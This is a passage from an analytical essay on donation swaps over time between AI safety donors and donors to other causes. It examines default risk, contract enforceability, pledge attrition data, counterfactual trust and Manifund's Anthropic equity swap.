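where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value. Under the logarithmic function γ is 1, and the fraction is simply the discount rate. Someone who discounts at 20% a year spends at a rate of 20% a year, and someone who discounts at 2% spends at 2%.

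With two funders, the result is much more extreme. If both set their plans at the same time, the impatient one pays for everything at first, and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. Writing *B* for a budget and the subscripts *H* and *L* for the funders with the high and low discount rates, the change happens after

*t* = ln(1 + *B*_*H*α_*H*/(*B*_*L*α_*L*))/α_*H* years.

If two funders have $10 million each and discount rates of 20% and 2%, the impatient funder supports the cause alone for 12 years. The patient funder waits because they think the cause already receives too much money in those years. Trammell finds that even a slight difference in discount rates produces this division.

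The impatient funder can do better still by spending faster and relying on the patient funder to take over. In the example, the impatient funder's money then runs out after about 8 years instead of 12. The patient funder must start earlier than they would like, and total spending drops by about 59% when they take over.

A donor who front-loads AI safety giving is in a similar position to the impatient funder. If Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's shareholders will support the field later, a small donor can spend everything now without leaving the field short of money. The argument depends on that later support. Trammell also examines an impatient funder who doubts that others will give later and so saves some money for later years. In the example, that funder would start by spending $2 million a year instead of about $2.5 million.

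The model fits Alice and Bob less well because its funders want the same thing, so each can respond to the other's spending by changing when they give. Bob doesn't want to fund AI safety in any year. If Alice spends her whole budget in 2026, he has no reason to take over in 2027 unless she offers him something in return. Trammell notes that earlier economists studied people who spend on their own consumption, and found that patient people lend to impatient ones and come to own a growing share of the wealth. A swap over time is closer to this case, since Bob lends and ends up directing more money than he started with.

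The funders in the model also agree about what money achieves in each year, but Alice and Bob may not. If Alice thinks there is an 18% chance of catastrophe each year, whatever anyone spends, she will behave much as if she had a discount rate of 20%. However, evidence could resolve a disagreement about risk, unlike a difference in patience. If it persuaded Bob that Alice is right, he might want to fund AI safety early himself.

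The model is more useful for estimating what a borrowing limit costs someone like Alice. A funder who lives off a growing income and can't borrow against it has to spend roughly what comes in. With investment returns of 7% and income growth of 2%, that is 5% a year of the present value of all their income. By Trammell's formula for a lone funder, someone with logarithmic preferences who wants to spend 20% a year but must spend 5% would give up 47% of their whole budget to remove the limit.

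That figure assumes the funder could then borrow at the same 7% that investments earn. At the 21% in Colbourn's agreements, nearly all the benefit would disappear, because that rate is about as high as the funder's own discount rate. An impatient donor who can't borrow has a strong reason to look for a swap, but not a strong reason to accept Colbourn's rate.

Trammell also shows that the two funders can both do better by cooperating, for example by avoiding the sudden drop in spending. They don't need a contract, because each can watch what the other spends and go back to acting alone if the other cheats, and that threat is enough to keep both honest. Alice and Bob could partly copy this with a series of small swaps, in which Bob makes each new gift only if Alice has made her last repayment.

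## Whether the later donation will be paid

Once Bob has given to AI safety, he has nothing left to withhold. If Alice does not pay in 2031, global health loses the whole later donation, and Bob is left with only whatever good he thinks his AI safety gift did. Alice takes almost no risk, because she owes nothing until Bob has given.

Grilo expected to receive 90% of what Colbourn owed him, and needed 60% for the agreement to beat his investments. The other 10% has to account for several ways the payment could fail. Suppose, with invented figures, there is a 4% chance that Alice can't pay, a 1% chance that she dies and her estate doesn't pay, a 5% chance that she changes her mind, and a 1% chance that the donors disagree about whether the money is due. If these risks are independent, the chance that Bob's cause gets the money is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 89%. So Grilo's estimate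 is plausible for a partner he had reason to trust, but only if each risk is small.

### How a later payer could fail

Insolvency is most likely when Alice plans to pay from risky assets. Colbourn hoped to repay Grilo from start-up shares and cryptocurrency, which could lose value in the same crash. He also owes at least three people, and his largest payments, to Grilo and bruce, both fall due in January 2028. These sums are small for someone who owns a rental house, but he had offered to bet far more. If Alice goes bankrupt, lenders who hold security will normally be paid before Bob, who will share what is left with her other creditors. Bob should ask what else Alice has promised before he gives anything.

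Alice's death doesn't necessarily cancel her debt. Colbourn's agreement with Grilo requires payment if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive. Heirs who signed nothing don't generally have to pay from their own money, but an estate must settle its debts before they inherit. The donation could still go unpaid if the estate is too small or the executor never learns of the promise. Alice can deal with both problems cheaply by taking out life insurance and leaving a note with her will.

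She may also change her mind about global health, but she could be tempted to default even if her values stay the same. If she still thinks catastrophe is near in 2031, she may believe that giving the money she promised Bob to AI safety would save more lives than keeping her word. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* called this one of the main reasons to be wary of such agreements. Someone who thought the world was almost certainly doomed could rationally spend everything on trying to save it, and worry about their reputation only in the unlikely event that everyone survived.

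Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that even at 90% he would reject this reasoning, because he blamed the danger itself on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain. Grilo, who had also considered the possibility, was relying mainly on Colbourn's honesty. He also expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. That is only partly reassuring, because if Colbourn is equally worried in 2028, he will still want to fund PauseAI, and Grilo's gift will have been spent long before.

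Alice and Bob are unlikely to disagree about survival itself, because in almost any world where Bob could still collect, he can easily check whether an heir or a billion people are alive. They are more likely to argue about events that the terms leave out. For example, if AI has destroyed Alice's profession, she may feel she deserves to be excused. They should decide in advance whether she would get more time in that case.

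The belief that makes Alice willing to swap also gives her less reason to save. Someone who has stopped saving for retirement, as Kaufman thinks his household should, may not put money aside for Bob either. Colbourn planned to hold about half for the long term, matching his estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would get through the next five years. Bob can also take mild reassurance from Caplan's complaint about pessimists who don't borrow, since it suggests that few of them spend as if there were no future.

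Bob can't protect himself from default just by demanding a higher *k*. Alice's condition for agreeing, *kpw* < 1, assumes that she pays whenever the money is due. If she will pay only with probability *d*, the condition becomes *kpdw* < 1. With *p* at 90% and *w* at 1, a reliable donor can offer at most 1.11, but one with an even chance of defaulting can offer 2.22. A high *k* therefore drives away reliable donors first. Alice may have good reasons for a generous offer, such as a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but Bob should find out what they are.

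### Reputation, instalments and gifts to charity

*Trust* between the donors costs less than any contract. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) suggests that friends may not need formal checks, and that other people can use transparency, reporting and audits. These checks suit a promise such as becoming vegetarian, which a person keeps or breaks every day, but Alice has nothing to report until her payment is due. She could send Bob a yearly statement of her savings, but that would only warn him of trouble.

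Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums he was betting, but he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Publicity makes reputation a stronger safeguard. In a comment at Econlib (2017), Scott Sumner suggested that the point of Caplan and Yudkowsky's wager might be to put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record. People who remember the predictions may also notice if the loser doesn't pay.

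However, a reputation can secure only a debt smaller than the reputation is worth to the debtor, and it matters less to someone who expects the world to end soon. A default damages a reputation only if other people find out about it, so reputation is of little use in a private swap. Colbourn may well have paid bruce's July 2026 instalment on time, but if he hadn't, few people would know unless bruce complained.

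Instalments limit what Bob can lose and warn him early if Alice is in difficulty, but they also reduce what she gains. Suppose Bob gives $10,000 and Alice repays it after five years. They could instead make five successive swaps of $2,000, with Alice repaying each after a year. Ignoring interest, Bob would never have more than $2,000 at risk, but AI safety would never have more than $2,000 ahead of schedule either, because the sum outstanding determines both. Alice has a reason to keep paying while she wants the next gift, but she loses that reason if she thinks 2029 is the last year in which gifts will matter.

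Colbourn thought that repaying through donations would make trust easier. A charity can issue a receipt, and nobody will suspect Bob of trying to enrich himself. But a donation may not reach the people it is meant to help. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* describes a study of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. The original signatories had given $201 billion, but 79% of it had gone into private foundations, where it can stay indefinitely. Alice could likewise move money into a foundation she controls and claim to have paid. The agreement should require her to pay a working charity by a fixed date and name a substitute in case that charity closes.

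### The collateral problem

One commenter on Grilo's post was willing to bet $1,000 to $10,000 against Colbourn if he secured the debt with a building or another asset that is hard to sell quickly. Colbourn was willing to use his house and asked for a watertight way to do it. Someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that a court would not enforce such an agreement.

A properly drafted loan may be able to be secured on property, but a sentence in a forum post is not enough. In England, a lender normally needs a charge made by deed and entered in the land register. American states have similar systems for recording mortgages. Rules on mortgage lending may apply, an existing mortgage lender gets its money first, and courts can be slow to force someone out of their home. Using a rental house as security avoids the last problem, but legal fees could still take much of the gain on a €10,000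 swap.

Alice could instead give cash to an escrow agent, who would pay Bob's charity in 2031. Both donors have to trust the agent, and Alice can't use the money in the meantime. Colbourn disliked this arrangement because he preferred to hold cryptocurrency. He could have put that into a smart contract, a program that holds digital assets and releases them under set conditions. But the code might have bugs, and it would need outside data to determine whether a billion people are alive.

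A smart contract also has to hold much more than the sum owed, because cryptocurrency can lose most of its value. To move €10,000 to PauseAI and guarantee that €20,000 would remain after a 70% fall, Colbourn would have had to lock up about €66,700.

This makes it even harder to answer the objection from Yudkowsky and others that Colbourn should donate his own money before locking up twice as much. Colbourn replied that he would get the excess collateral back, and that he meant to hold about half long term anyway. The first point is correct, so the true cost isn't €66,700. The second explains why he has savings he hasn't given away, but not why he should spend them on repaying Grilo instead of giving half as much to PauseAI directly, unless he expects them to more than double.

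The donors who could most easily prove that they will pay need a swap least. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that if Colbourn couldn't afford to give $10,000 himself, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have the money in four years.

| What Alice would repay from | Does the swap help her? | Can Bob secure the debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or shares she can sell | Rarely, since she can donate them now | Yes, through escrow |
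| A house that banks won't lend against | Yes | Possibly, with a registered charge |
| Shares she can't sell yet | Yes | Often not, because the same restrictions may stop her pledging them |
| Future salary | Yes | No |

A house is the best case for both donors, because a private lender who cares more about the property than the borrower's income could lend to someone banks have refused, such as Colbourn.

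Ordinary donors most often want a swap because their later donation would come from future salary, which is the hardest source of money to secure. Courts won't order Alice to keep her job. She might lose it, have children, or leave for lower-paid work that she thinks does more good, as Kaufman did. A person who cares enough about AI safety to sign a swap may be especially likely to leave for such work.

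### What a court would enforce

The law treats a promise differently depending on whether the other person gave something for it.

| Kind of promise | English law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Bare promise to give | Not binding unless made by deed | Usually not binding, though some states enforce promises to charities |
| Promise made in exchange for something | Binding if the parties meant it to be | Generally binding |
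| Wager | Can be enforced since 2007 | Void in many states |

In *Re Hudson*, an English case from 1885, a man had promised £20,000 to a church fund in five yearly instalments and died after paying three. His estate did not have to pay the remaining £8,000, because the fund had given him nothing in return for the promise.

Bob gives something in return for Alice's promise, and this "consideration", as lawyers call it, can go to a third party such as PauseAI. *Bolton v Madden* (1873) involved a bargain much like a donation swap over time. Two subscribers to a charity could vote on whom it should help. One agreed to vote for the other's candidate in exchange for votes at the next election, and the court accepted this as a binding bargain. But if Bob gives first and Alice promises repayment afterwards out of gratitude, there is no consideration for her promise.

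A deed avoids that problem in England. Under the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, the document must make clear that it is a deed, and Alice must sign it in front of a witness who also signs. The Limitation Act 1980 generally gives Bob twelve years to sue after a missed payment, instead of the six for an ordinary contract. Grilo and Colbourn's informal signatures would not create a deed. Grilo's gift could still count as consideration, but a court might doubt that the two meant to be legally bound.

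Even if the contract is binding, it may be unclear what Bob has lost if Alice fails to pay a charity. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1968), a man transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow a weekly sum after his death. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay her because damages for the estate would have been an inadequate remedy. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 may also allow a charity to sue if the agreement identifies it and is meant to benefit it. Grilo avoided much of this difficulty by keeping the right to receive the money himself.

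In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law, also allows consideration to go to a third party. But many states have removed the special legal force of documents under seal, so calling something a deed may not make it more enforceable there. bruce's template could therefore be weaker in those states, because it is a "conditional gift deed" and bruce describes Colbourn's promise as separate from the gift to PauseAI US, while an American court would look for an exchange. bruce chose the template because it was easily accessible, and warned that it wasn't the strongest legal option.

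States disagree about whether a promise made directly to a charity is binding. In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974), Iowa's highest court followed the Restatement's rule that it can be, even if the charity did nothing in reliance on the promise. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to a synagogue. Neither decision would necessarily help Bob, because Alice makes her promise to him, and his charity may not know about it.

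Calling a swap a bet is also risky. English law used to make wagers void, but section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005 ended that rule. In New York, section 5-401 of the General Obligations Law makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful and contracts based on them void. A New York court might treat Alice's survival condition as such a bet.

A court might instead ignore the condition, since nobody collects any debt after human extinction. The agreement would then look like a loan. Colbourn's rate is 20.8% a year above inflation, which is higher than the 16% that New York generally allows on private loans below $250,000. A loan that breaks this limit can be void too. Bob could reply that the money went to charity and that Alice owes a donation. No reported case appears to settle the matter, or to concern a donation swap that depends on human survival.

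Hardship caused by AI would probably not excuse Alice in an English court, because judges rarely release people from contracts that have merely become harder to perform. But suing a bankrupt person achieves little, and suing someone abroad for €20,000 may cost more than it recovers. A signed agreement is still useful, because it records what the donors meant and gives Bob something to show Alice's executor.

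### How well people keep giving pledges

Too few swaps have reached their payment date to give a default rate. The nearest large body of evidence comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated how many members record donations after *t* years:

share recording = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*.

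The share starts at 59%, falls to 36% after two years and levels off at about 28%. After 3.67 years, the length of Grilo's agreement, it is 31%. Members who keep recording donations give a fairly stable amount, so the decline comes from members who stop recording any.

Some of them are still giving. The pledge doesn't require members to report donations, and one commenter on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* had kept it for ten years while barely reporting anything. Whitfield tried to find out how common this was. When Giving What We Can surveyed members with no recorded donations in 2023, only about 10% answered. Of 48 respondents, 28 said they had donated.

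Staff then contacted 50 of the people who had not answered. Six said how much they had donated to highly effective charities, and all six reported zero. Two others said they had donated but did not say how much. Six people are a small sample, but members who had kept their pledge would presumably have been more willing to reply. Whitfield combined the surveys and calculated that about 40% of members who had pledged before 2023 gave to highly effective charities that year. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that members drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated.

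If Alice were no more reliable than this, few swaps would make sense. With a 40% chance of receiving the money, Grilo would have needed a *k* of about 3 to match his investments, and with a 31% chance, about 3.9. Counting only the decline from the first-year level gives a more favorable estimate, because it leaves out people who never recorded anything. On that basis, the share falls to 52% of its starting point after 3.67 years, still below the 60% that Grilo needed.

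A promise to one person should be more likely to be kept than a Giving What We Can pledge. Bob has already paid, he will remember the date, and he can ask for the donation he was promised. Nobody demands payment from a Giving What We Can member who stops giving, and a member who misses one year can give again the next. Most people who answered the follow-up survey either still intended to donate or had given nothing because they lacked income.

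Lack of income is a worse problem for Alice than for someone who has taken a pledge. A 10% pledge shrinks if the donor's salary falls, while Alice's debt to Bob is a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation. She also has to give to a cause that she may not consider the best, whereas Giving What We Can members choose their own charities. The pledge figures show how often people fail to keep a promise to give when nobody enforces it, but they aren't enough to estimate *q* for a particular partner.

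Giving What We Can also has a temporary Trial Pledge, and people who move from it to the full pledge stay much longer than the average member, which offers some support for starting small. The trial probably works partly by filtering out people who would have stopped anyway. Bob could get the same benefit from a first swap of a few hundred dollars, with the later donation due within a year, though a person who repays $500 may still be unable to repay $50,000.

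## Whether the swap moves money that would not have moved anyway

Even if Alice pays every dollar on time, global health is no better off if she would have given the same money to it without a swap. Likewise, Bob's gift gains Alice nothing if he was going to fund AI safety anyway. A court can't fix either problem, because both donors have done what they promised.

Each donor needs to trust both that the other will keep their promise (factual trust) and that the other would not have done the same thing without the swap (counterfactual trust). Kaufman notes in *Counterfactual Trust* that counterfactual trust rarely matters in ordinary shopping, since nobody buying milk worries that the shop would have given it away. It does matter when a neighbour offers, for a fee, to drop a plan for a second storey that would block someone's sea view, because the person with the view can't tell whether the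 neighbour ever wanted the extension.

Ord says that contract law seems unable to secure counterfactual trust, and that such trust is harder to establish in a longer agreement because it is hard to predict what anyone would otherwise be doing years from now. Both points count against swaps over time. He thinks counterfactual trust is easiest when both sides act within about a year and are friends, or at least people of known good character, who can believe each other's account of what they would have done. Alice and Bob might trust each other in this way, but they would not both act within a year.

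A drawback of trading with a friend is that they might have helped for nothing. Similarly, two donors from the same movement may be honest with each other, but each might have funded the other's cause without the swap.

### A tax swap that leaves one donor worse off

A reader of the EA donation swap system's announcement showed how a swap could go wrong even if nobody lies. Donor A has $2,000 and is neutral between the research group Rethink Priorities and the Against Malaria Foundation. Only a gift to Rethink Priorities would reduce A's taxes, so A plans to give the group all $2,000. Donor B has $1,000 and values a dollar to Rethink Priorities more than 100 times as highly as one spent on malaria nets. B gets tax relief only on the malaria donation, and without a swap would give Rethink Priorities about $850, which costs B the same as a deductible $1,000 donation after tax relief.

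A likes helping other donors and offers to swap $1,000. B gives $1,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, and in return A gives $1,000 to Rethink Priorities. A then gives the remaining $1,000 to Rethink Priorities too.

| | Rethink Priorities | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | $2,850 | $0 |
| Swap | $2,000 | $1,000 |

B's favourite charity has lost $850. B values the malaria donation less than a $10 donation to Rethink Priorities, so it hardly makes up for the loss. A did everything the swap required, but would have given the $1,000 to Rethink Priorities anyway.

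The organisers agreed that this was a problem. Their only safeguard was that donors could reject a match, which doesn't help a donor who can't see what is wrong with it. They suggested asking all donors where their money would go without a match, and showing each donor's answer to the other. In this example, that would have been enough to reveal the problem, because B would have learned that A was going to support Rethink Priorities anyway.

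### An early payer who already supports AI safety

In a swap over time, Bob could be like Donor A. Suppose he would have given a fraction *a* of his money to AI safety without the swap. Each dollar he gives then adds only 1 − *a* dollars to AI safety, so Alice should agree only if

*kpw* < 1 − *a*.

If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance she will have to pay, and she values later money as much as present money, she can normally offer up to $2 later for each $1 Bob gives to AI safety now. If Bob would have given 30% of that money to AI safety anyway, she can offer only $1.40. The least Bob can accept falls in the same proportion, from $1.33 to $0.93, because the swap takes only 70% of his gift away from global health. They can therefore still find terms that suit both.

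If Alice doesn't know about the 30%, she might agree to a ratio of 1.63, which would otherwise split the gain evenly. She would then owe $2.33 for every dollar the swap added. That is above her limit of 2, so she would have been better off without the swap.

### A later payer who would have given anyway

Bob faces the same risk with Alice's repayment. Grilo expected to receive 90% of what Colbourn owed him and needed 60% for the agreement to be worthwhile. If the 90% covers only the chance of payment, the agreement is still worthwhile as long as Colbourn had less than about a one-in-three chance of giving the same money to the same cause anyway. That seems a safe assumption, because Colbourn wrote in a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he very much approved of Grilo's concern for animals, but that his own priority for the next few years was reducing the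 risk from AI.

It will be harder to tell whether other later payers would have given anyway. A donor who thinks highly of global health can offer Bob a better ratio, but she is also more likely to have supported it without the swap. The partner who can offer Bob the best ratio may therefore add the least new money to global health.

The survival condition makes this worse. Alice owes the money only if no catastrophe has happened by 2030, and in that case she may have decided that AI is less dangerous than she thought, or that AI safety groups have all the money they can use. She would then be looking for another cause, and global health is an obvious choice. So if she does have to pay, the chance that she would have given to global health anyway is higher than it looked in 2026.

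If Alice is still frightened of AI in 2031, she is more likely to default. But if she does pay, Bob can be fairly sure that the swap caused the donation.

### How different the alternative must be

In *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), Kaufman asks how strict to be about money that a person would have given anyway. He imagines offering to donate $50 to the Against Malaria Foundation if someone completes a task, and lists ten things he might do with the money if they don't, ranging from making the donation anyway to burning a $50 bill. He would call the donation counterfactual only if he would otherwise have burned the money or spent it on himself. This excludes cases where he would have given it to another charity that effective altruists often support, or given an extra $50 to the same charity the next year.

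Hardly any donation swap would meet this standard, since both donors would normally have given their money to some charity anyway. But in July 2026, Kaufman said he would also accept money that would otherwise have gone to a charity he considered far less effective. Alice's repayment meets that looser standard if Bob thinks the AI safety work she would otherwise have funded in 2031 is nearly worthless.

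His rule about next year's donations is sensible for Alice's repayment. If she would have given global health $15,000 in 2032 anyway, moving that gift to 2031 achieves little. But the rule is too strict for Bob's gift, because Alice is paying mainly to get money to AI safety sooner. Suppose she expects no catastrophe but thinks AI safety funding will more than triple by 2031, so that a dollar then does 30% as much good as a dollar now. If Bob would have given AI safety $10,000 in 2031, getting it in 2026 is still worth 70% as much to her as $10,000 he would never have given.

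### When a large funder gives less

Even if neither donor would have given without the swap, someone else might have. Kaufman raises this possibility in *Counterfactual Trust* for charities that can use only a limited amount of money. If Bob's gift fills a gap in a group's budget, a large funder that was going to fill it can give less.

Nobody seems to have measured how often large AI safety funders cut their grants in response to other people's donations, so this example uses an invented rate. Bob gives $10,000 to an AI safety group, and a large funder responds by cutting its grant by $5,000. The group gains only $5,000, but Alice still owes *k* times the full $10,000. If Alice thinks the $5,000 that the funder saved does no good, the highest *k* she can offer falls by half.

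The lowest ratio Bob will accept doesn't fall this time, because he has given up the whole $10,000. Displacement by a third party can therefore make a swap impossible, whereas Bob's own support for AI safety only changes the ratio at which they swap. The table assumes Bob needs a ratio of at least 1.33.

| Alice's *p* | Alice's *w* | Highest *k*, nothing displaced | Highest *k*, half displaced | Still possible? |
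|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.22 | 1.11 | No |
| 100% | 0.303 | 3.30 | 1.65 | Yes |

Displacement can also happen when Alice repays. If half of her donation to global health replaces money from other funders, Bob's lowest ratio doubles to about 2.66. Only the donor in the last row could offer that much, and only if Bob's donation to AI safety displaced no other money.

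These figures are too pessimistic if the funder spends the $5,000 on something else that Alice values. If it goes to AI safety work that she considers 60% as good, she loses only 20% of the benefit of Bob's gift. Her highest ratio in the first row would then be 1.6 instead of 1.0, and a swap would be possible again.

Kaufman saw this as a weak reason to support charities that also attract people with similar values, because those people will probably spend any money they save on something the donor likes. He was more worried about compromise charities, which people with very different values can agree to support. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and malaria nets, so it could spend its savings on another AI safety group or on nets. Alice would be disappointed if it chose nets, which would delight Bob.

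Alice can reduce the risk by choosing a group that large funders avoid. Both existing swaps supported PauseAI organisations, which Coefficient Giving seems unlikely to fund, so the swaps probably displaced very little other funding. A group that gets most of its budget from one large funder is a worse choice, unless it can show that the funder has already decided the size of its grant. Alice could ask the group what would happen to its other grants if it received another $10,000.

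### Evidence about what a donor would have done

Past donations are the most obvious evidence of where a donor's money would have gone without a swap, but they can be misleading. Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. If Colbourn had assumed that 78% of the €10,000 would go to AI safety anyway, he would have expected the swap to add only €2,200, and each extra euro to cost him about €9 in later donations. But Grilo had changed his mind and now preferred animal welfare. Even if he hadn't, Colbourn wanted the money to go to PauseAI, not to that fund.

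Organisations with published rules are easier to predict. In *Moral Trade Proposal with 95-100% Surplus*, Rowlett (2024) proposed a trade between two funds, one run by Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, and the other by Animal Charity Evaluators. Both funds recommend the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Each would move an extra $50,000 to the institute from the other charities it supports. Rowlett estimated that each side would get 95–100% more value from its $50,000, because the other fund's money would now also go to a charity that side rates highly.

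Since both funds already supported the institute, each had reason to wonder whether the other would have given it more anyway. Rowlett thought each could mostly tell from the other's record. Animal Charity Evaluators had divided its money in consistent proportions, and Giving Green had published detailed reasons for its choices. But Giving Green's grants were less regular, at $50,000 per charity in its first round and between $50,000 and $100,000 in its second. That difference of up to $50,000 is as large as the amount Giving Green would have moved in the trade. Its past giving alone therefore could not show what the trade had changed.

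In an earlier post, he suggested that donors could also publish how they compare charities and partly commit to following that method. An outside evaluator could then estimate what they would otherwise have given. California does something similar for carbon offsets, where evaluators estimate how much a project would have emitted without the scheme and compare that with its actual emissions. Prediction markets might help too, though he doubted they were large enough. These methods could suit a trade between large funds, but paying an evaluator would use up much of the gain from a €10,000 swap.

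Rowlett also gives a rough guide to how much checking a partner needs. If Alice thinks a dollar for global health does less than about 40% as much good as one for her own cause, Bob can easily believe that she wouldn't have given it anyway. If she puts it above 80%, he should be much more doubtful. Rowlett calls these percentages somewhat arbitrary. At a ratio of 2 and a bank rate of 9%, a later payer should prefer a swap to a loan only if she values the early payer's cause at least about 31% as much as her own. Rowlett's guide suggests that someone slightly above that level, who has a reason to swap, is still unlikely to have given anyway.

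Two individuals can more simply write down their plans before they discuss terms. Bob could state how he meant to divide his 2026 donations, and Alice could do the same for 2031. A plan that someone wrote before hearing about the swap is much better evidence of what they would have given without it than a plan they wrote to get good terms.

The agreement can also count only donations above a fixed baseline. If Alice usually gives global health $2,000 a year and owes Bob a $15,000 donation, she would have to give $17,000 in total that year. Bob can check this from her receipts, so part of the problem becomes one of factual trust, which a contract helps with. The baseline fails if Alice would have increased her usual gift anyway, for example because her salary had doubled.

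### Partners from outside the movement

Even apart from the publicity, it makes sense for Colbourn to prefer partners who wouldn't otherwise have given to PauseAI or to effective altruism's other causes. If he thinks animal charities do some good, he gains less from a swap that takes money away from them. The loss is much smaller if the partner would have spent the money on a new car.

Caplan is close to the ideal partner in this respect. He scoffs at the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, so he would presumably never have sent Colbourn money to help prevent it. But his stake was tiny, and Colbourn doesn't have to donate it.

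But outsiders have less reason to trust Colbourn to repay them, and he would find it harder to predict what they would otherwise have done with the money. They are also harder to find, since someone who gives little to charity has to be willing to wait years to be repaid. An effective altruist with a clear record of supporting only animal charities may be a more practical choice, even if the swap adds a little less in Colbourn's view.

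### Reasons to misstate a preference

Alice and Bob can each get better terms by understating their interest in the other's cause. If Bob hides his sympathy for AI safety, his whole gift looks additional and he can ask for a higher *k*. If Alice hides her respect for global health, her repayment looks additional and she can claim that she can't afford a high *k*.

*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025, an early draft) describes a similar incentive in politics. In Pelc's model, a Democrat and a Republican each plan to give $100 to their own party, and consider giving it to a public park instead. Pelc argues that each side has a reason to misstate how strongly it holds its beliefs, because the other gains more from a deal with a committed opponent. His equations don't quite support this, since neither side's payoff depends on how strongly the other feels. Conviction may still matter as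 evidence, because a committed Republican is more likely to have really planned to donate.

He also surveyed 2,244 Americans about such a deal. The most common worry they chose from a list was that the other person would not keep the deal. About 27% chose this for a deal about party donations, and 23% for one about abortion. But the list had no option for doubting that the other person had ever meant to donate, and the question stated as fact that they had planned to. The survey therefore measures concern about factual trust and provides little evidence about counterfactual trust.

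Rowlett doubts that dishonesty will be a large problem, because building a false record means making donations that one considers second best, for only slightly better terms in some future trade. That is a good reason to trust a long record of donations, but a weaker reason to trust a stated plan, since a donor can lie about a plan without donating anything. A donor who is almost indifferent between two causes also gives up little by building a false record, and has the most sympathy for the other cause to hide.

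A donor can also cause harm without lying. Kaufman worried that if people could sell a promise to be vegetarian, some would eat meat just to get paid to stop. Likewise, if Bob were inclined to give AI safety $10,000 in 2026, he might hold the money back, hoping to find someone like Colbourn to repay him double. If he had found nobody by 2028, AI safety would have gone without his $10,000 for two years, during the period when Alice thinks money matters most.

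Ord accepts that such incentives could cancel much of the gain from moral trade, but thinks they are unlikely to make things worse overall. He argues that people would stop offering trades if they strongly believed the offers were doing harm. But someone would have to notice the harm first, and it is hard to see when Bob quietly postpones a donation. With only one publicly known later payer, few donors will probably plan their giving around the chance of a swap. A large marketplace with a standing offer to repay double would give many more donors a reason to wait.

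## Company shares, donor-advised funds and legal limits

Two donors who agree about AI may still have reason to swap, because their money comes in different forms. An employee of an AI company may own valuable shares but have little cash. Someone with money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) can use it to support a research charity but not an election campaign. A nonprofit that refuses donations from AI company staff may accept the same sum from someone else. Swaps could put each kind of money where it is most useful, but US law forbids some swaps and leaves the status of others unclear.

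### Manifund's equity swap

Manifund (2025), a nonprofit that runs a website for funding charitable projects, proposed a swap for Anthropic's staff while the company was still private. In its example, Alice, an employee, wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Dave, a donor, earns enough to give away $200,000 a year.

1. Alice gives Manifund $25,000 of Anthropic shares, at a price that values the company at about $60 billion.
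2. Anthropic adds three shares for each of hers, which brings the total to $100,000.
3. Dave gives Manifund $100,000 in cash.
4. They exchange, so that Alice directs the cash and Dave directs the shares.
5. Alice sends the $100,000 to MATS at once.
6. After Anthropic goes public, Dave asks Manifund to sell the shares and give the proceeds to a charity he chooses.

This Alice gets AI safety funded now, like a later payer, and Dave waits, like an early payer. But they could share every belief about AI and still have reasons to swap. Alice owns a lot of Anthropic stock, so she may want to protect some of her giving in case the company does badly. Dave couldn't easily buy Anthropic shares in 2025, and the swap would let him give more if the company does well. Manifund also thought that Alice might care about different things by 2028, and that Anthropic's growth would bring in so much new money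 that her later gift would matter less.

That last reason may count against Dave. If he supports the same causes as Anthropic's staff, his shares will be worth most when those causes already have plenty of money. He gains more from the swap if he supports a cause they neglect.

The swap also creates no new cash. It only changes who chooses which charities get Dave's $100,000 now and the value of the shares later. AI safety therefore gets money sooner only if Dave would otherwise have saved his cash or given it to another cause. If he was going to fund MATS anyway, Alice has given up control of the shares without getting AI safety any money sooner.

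### Shares compared with a fixed promise

Manifund's example assumes that the shares rise fivefold by 2028. The table adds a case in which they fall by 80%. It also shows the results if Alice kept the $100,000 of shares and instead promised Dave's charity $150,000 (a *k* of 1.5, ignoring inflation). MATS gets $100,000 at the start in every case.

| Share price by 2028 | Dave's charity gets, equity swap | Dave's charity gets, fixed promise | Alice's shares, after the promised payment |
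|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold | $500,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 left |
| Falls by 80% | $20,000 | $150,000, if Alice can pay | $130,000 short |

With the promise, Alice bears the risk of a fall in the shares for as long as she is solvent. After an 80% fall, she would need to find $130,000 elsewhere, probably from a salary that depends on the same company, so Dave's money is least safe when the shares do badly. In the equity swap, Dave explicitly accepts the risk of a fall and gets any gain in full in return.

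Whether he should accept it depends on what else he could do with the cash. A global share fund with a real return of 5% a year would turn $100,000 into about $116,000 in three years. If the two outcomes in the table were the only possible ones, the equity swap would beat the fund on average, provided the chance of the fivefold rise was above about 20%.

Dave also has to trust Alice much less. Manifund already holds the shares when they make the swap, so she can't spend them, lose them to creditors or change her mind. Employees usually can't offer restricted shares as security for a promise, but they can give them away if the company allows it.

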